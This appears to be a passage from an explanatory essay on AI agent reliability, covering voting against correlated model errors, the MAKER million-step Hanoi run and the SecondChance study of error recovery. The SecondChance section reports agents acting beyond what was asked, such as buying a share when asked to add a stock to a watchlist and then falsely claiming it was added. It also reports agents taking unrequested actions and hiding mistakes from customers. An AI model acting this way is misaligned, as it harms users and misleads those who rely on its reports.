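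Von Neumann also considered mistakes by the part that counts the votes. If it reverses the result 1% of the time, three voters produce a wrong answer 3.7% of the time instead of 2.8%, and adding more voters can't bring the rate below 1%.

Voting works much less well if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared cause that misleads all of them. A majority vote of three would then be wrong 5.8% of the time, and even a vote of a thousand would be wrong at least 5% of the time.

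Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 programs, which students at two universities had written independently from one specification, on a million test cases each. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This showed that people who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

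Language models also share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Shared errors may not fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models also lower a vote's accuracy. A designer also has to find out which model is best before relying on it.

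Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging the predictions of three unbiased, equally accurate forecasters cuts the mean squared error by two-thirds if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

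Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they tended to agree when both were wrong. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

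### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work extremely well on the right kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player must move a stack of disks to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate soon fell to zero with more disks.

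Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the laboratory behind most of the work. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
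- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER puts into the next request. Each request leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning can't cause contextual drag. But if MAKER ever accepted a wrong position, every later request would build on it.

To prevent this, MAKER asks for each move several times and continues until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

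1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If 1% of answers are wrong and *k* is 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million steps. If these errors are independent, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without one is about one in three.

| Lead required (*k*) | If 1% of answers are wrong | If 0.1% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
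| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | above 99.99% |

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. If 1% of answers are wrong, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion. Total computation therefore grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

This depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each request asked for 1,000 moves and the model got each move right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would have every move right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost about 17,000 times as much as it does with one move per request.

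They first tried several models on a sample of moves to estimate each one's error rate and choose *k*. The cheapest suitable model from a commercial provider was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and they expected it to save thousands of dollars compared with the alternatives. With a lead of three votes, the full run took at least 3.1 million answers, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

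Even so, the errors were not entirely independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the program accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. MAKER discards both kinds of answer and asks again. Length was a useful sign of error, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

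One step still needed 18 votes. The model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg when the top disk was disk 2, and it tried to move disk 13 there. The wrong answers described the resulting position in two ways, which split their votes between two candidates. The right answer won, but the run might have failed if one wrong answer had been more common than the right one at this step. More votes would not have helped then, because they make the most common answer more likely to win whether it is right or wrong.

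### When nobody supplies the steps

The run shows that prevention by voting can work across a million steps when each step is small and someone has already worked out the steps. Every request in this run included the strategy, which was the hard part. Cognizant describes the system as carrying out a known plan, and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work.

Voting can't reveal a mistake in the plan itself. Suppose a designer used the same method for the errand with the key, and every request included the old directory listing. Every answer would give eight as the closing time, and the system would send its owner to a shop that had already closed.

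Other features of the puzzle helped. The model needs to know only the position of the disks, while a step in a legal case or a software project may depend on hundreds of earlier decisions. Two right answers to a Hanoi step are identical, so a program can count them, whereas two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the error rate before they started. On most tasks, a designer would have to estimate it from a few examples that someone had checked.

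In a small test of a more general version, the model also proposed how to split each problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a system can find its own steps, but the model was probably trained on many explanations of the well-known methods for breaking multiplication into smaller steps.

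### Starting from someone else's mistake

In MAKER, voting normally eliminates a wrong answer before the system acts on it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested what agents do after a mistaken action has taken effect.

The researchers collected mistakes that agents had made by themselves. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks from three existing tests. In τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer of a phone company or bank. In BFCL, it carries out a series of scripted requests, such as placing a trading order. In AppWorld, it uses a person's apps. A program then looked for changes that differed from a reference solution. After further checks, the researchers kept 129 errors. For each one, they could restore the conversation and data to their state just after the error.

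These errors are often silent. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports that the action succeeded, and the agent sees no contradiction. Many earlier tests of recovery used artificial faults, such as a tool that stops working, which are much easier to detect.

Twelve models continued from the same errors: the ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two OpenAI models did not run the AppWorld tasks. Each model faced each error with four levels of help:

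- **None:** the model simply continues the task.
- **A notice:** one sentence tells the model that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **The location:** the message also names the action.
- **A repair plan:** the model learns what the action changed, how to undo it if there is a known way, and when to involve the user.

There were 5,760 runs in total. A run counted as a complete recovery only if the agent corrected the error, left other protected data intact and finished the original task. In τ²-bench, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims.

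| Help | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1 Sol: recovered completely | All models: corrected the error | All models: recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the 12 models, but it recovered completely from only 16% of errors without help and 27% with a plan. These rates include unfixable errors. Of the 129 errors, 57 had a known fix, 15 were proven to have none, and the other 57 were unresolved. Among the fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely from 54% with a plan, while six of the 12 models still managed less than 10%.

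### What each kind of help added

The four levels closely match the tasks of detection, localisation and correction. A notice removes the need to detect the error, a location also removes the need to find it, and a plan supplies most of the correction. Notices and locations made almost no difference for 11 of the 12 models. Those models rarely undid the faulty action even when a message identified it as a mistake.

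A repair plan helped much more, raising the rate of correction by 10 percentage points in τ²-bench, 14 in BFCL and 3 in AppWorld compared with no help. But the plan contains several kinds of information, so we can't tell whether the models mainly lacked an understanding of the damage, a method for undoing it, or a clear instruction to do so.

Dokme and colleagues repeated the test three times for each of the 37 fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol differ sharply between the two benchmarks.

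| Help | τ²-bench: corrected | τ²-bench: recovered completely | BFCL: corrected | BFCL: recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| Notice | 61% | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| Location | 70% | 59% | 19% | 5% |
| Repair plan | 91% | 81% | 74% | 37% |

In τ²-bench, each extra piece of information helped. In BFCL, notice of an error and its location may have done slight harm, although with only 19 errors the small drops could be due to chance. So a good detector could help this model a great deal when it serves phone customers but not at all when it handles scripted requests.

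The τ²-bench results also suggest rapid progress. GPT-5.5, which was only in the repeated test, corrected none of these errors in 54 runs without help, while GPT-6.1 Sol corrected half of them. However, all 18 errors come from 14 phone-service tasks, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

In a separate test with the ten open-weight models and 18 BFCL errors, adding the exact commands that would undo the mistake raised the rate of correction by another 14 percentage points over the plan. The rate of complete recovery rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. The models undid more of the damage but often failed to finish the task they had started.

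### A mistake with someone else's name on it

The two OpenAI models always started from another model's mistake, because only the open-weight models had made the original attempts. Most of the other runs did too. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same error in the same situation, but it does not establish how well each model recovers from its own errors.

Having a strong model continue a weak model's conversation could make mistakes easier or harder to correct. The strong model may recognise a mistake easily because it would not have made it. But it may not understand why the weak model acted as it did, and it has to continue from a conversation that contains the weak model's confused output.

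The reasoning settings may also have lowered the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol and the gpt-oss models ran with low reasoning effort, and the researchers switched off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini and some of the Qwen models. The main comparison used one run for each combination of model, error and level of help. Dokme and colleagues chose the 129 errors for variety, so the results don't show how often agents make errors in ordinary use.

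### Finished tasks and unfinished repairs

Tests of agents usually check whether the agent completed its task, but this can miss damage. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original success test left the error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. In τ²-bench, GPT-5.5 passed the test in 36 of its 54 unaided runs without correcting any errors.

With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench, but the customer did not get what they had asked for in any of those ten cases. An evaluation that measured only correction would have ranked it above several models that completed some recoveries.

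Many agents also didn't tell the customer about their mistakes. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1 Sol disclosed the mistake in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the mistake in 61% of its runs but never corrected it. Even without a correction, admitting the mistake gives the customer a chance to get help elsewhere.

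Models sometimes undid a successful repair. With a repair plan, they corrected the error in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them (11%). Ten of these were BFCL runs by open-weight models, and in each the agent had taken an action that nobody had requested. In another test, the researchers' program made the repair before the model continued, and the models undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A system that checks only once, immediately after a repair, would miss all of these reversals.

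Failed attempts also add to the number of model calls needed for each recovery. Dokme and colleagues divided the total calls to each model, including those in failed runs, by the number of complete recoveries. With a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol needed 21 calls per recovery on the fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415.

### Errors with no way back

No model corrected any of the 15 errors that the researchers had proved impossible to fix. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share, then said it had added the stock to the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, so the record can never return to its original state.

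In this study, an error is "impossible to fix" if no available action can restore the required data. This is a strict standard, and such an error does not always cause lasting harm. For example, a user whose order is cancelled in time may have lost nothing, even though the cancelled order stays in the records.

The researchers also examined 30 of the BFCL attempts step by step to see when repair became impossible. In nine, repair was possible just before the mistaken action but impossible just after it, so only a check before the action could have helped. In 14, repair remained possible until the end of the task, so the agent had plenty of time to fix the mistake. The other seven were unclear.

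In these simulations, little changes unless the agent acts. In ordinary life, mistakes often become harder to fix over time, as when a parcel ordered by mistake leaves the warehouse an hour later. Early detection would matter more in such situations than it did in these 30 cases.

Current agents may also be unable to carry out a repair that is possible. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were never corrected by any model in any run, whatever help the model received. After an agent deleted a record in AppWorld, open-weight models with a repair plan restored it in only 2 of 60 runs, although a working method existed every time. A designer who relies on recovery therefore needs evidence that the agent can carry out the repair.

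### Time to failure and time to repair

Engineers have a standard formula for comparing prevention with repair. A system's availability is the share of time that it works, which over a long period is

MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. If a system runs for 99 hours on average before it fails, and a repair takes one hour, its availability is 99/100, or 99%.

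Doubling the time to failure gives an availability of 198/199, or about 99.5%. Halving the repair time gives 99/99.5, which is the same, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. If faster repair costs less than fewer failures, a designer who cares only about availability should choose faster repair.

For a system with false beliefs, repair time must include the time it takes to detect the error. This may be by far the longest part, as when an outdated verdict stays in an agent's memory for weeks. In such cases, better detection can raise availability a great deal even if correction takes just as long.

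But the two improvements are equal only if every failure can be repaired and does no lasting harm before it is repaired. Over 10,000 hours, the system with twice the time to failure fails about 50 times, and the one with faster repairs fails about 100 times. If one failure in ten permanently deletes something, the first system causes about five such losses and the second about ten, although both are available 99.5% of the time.
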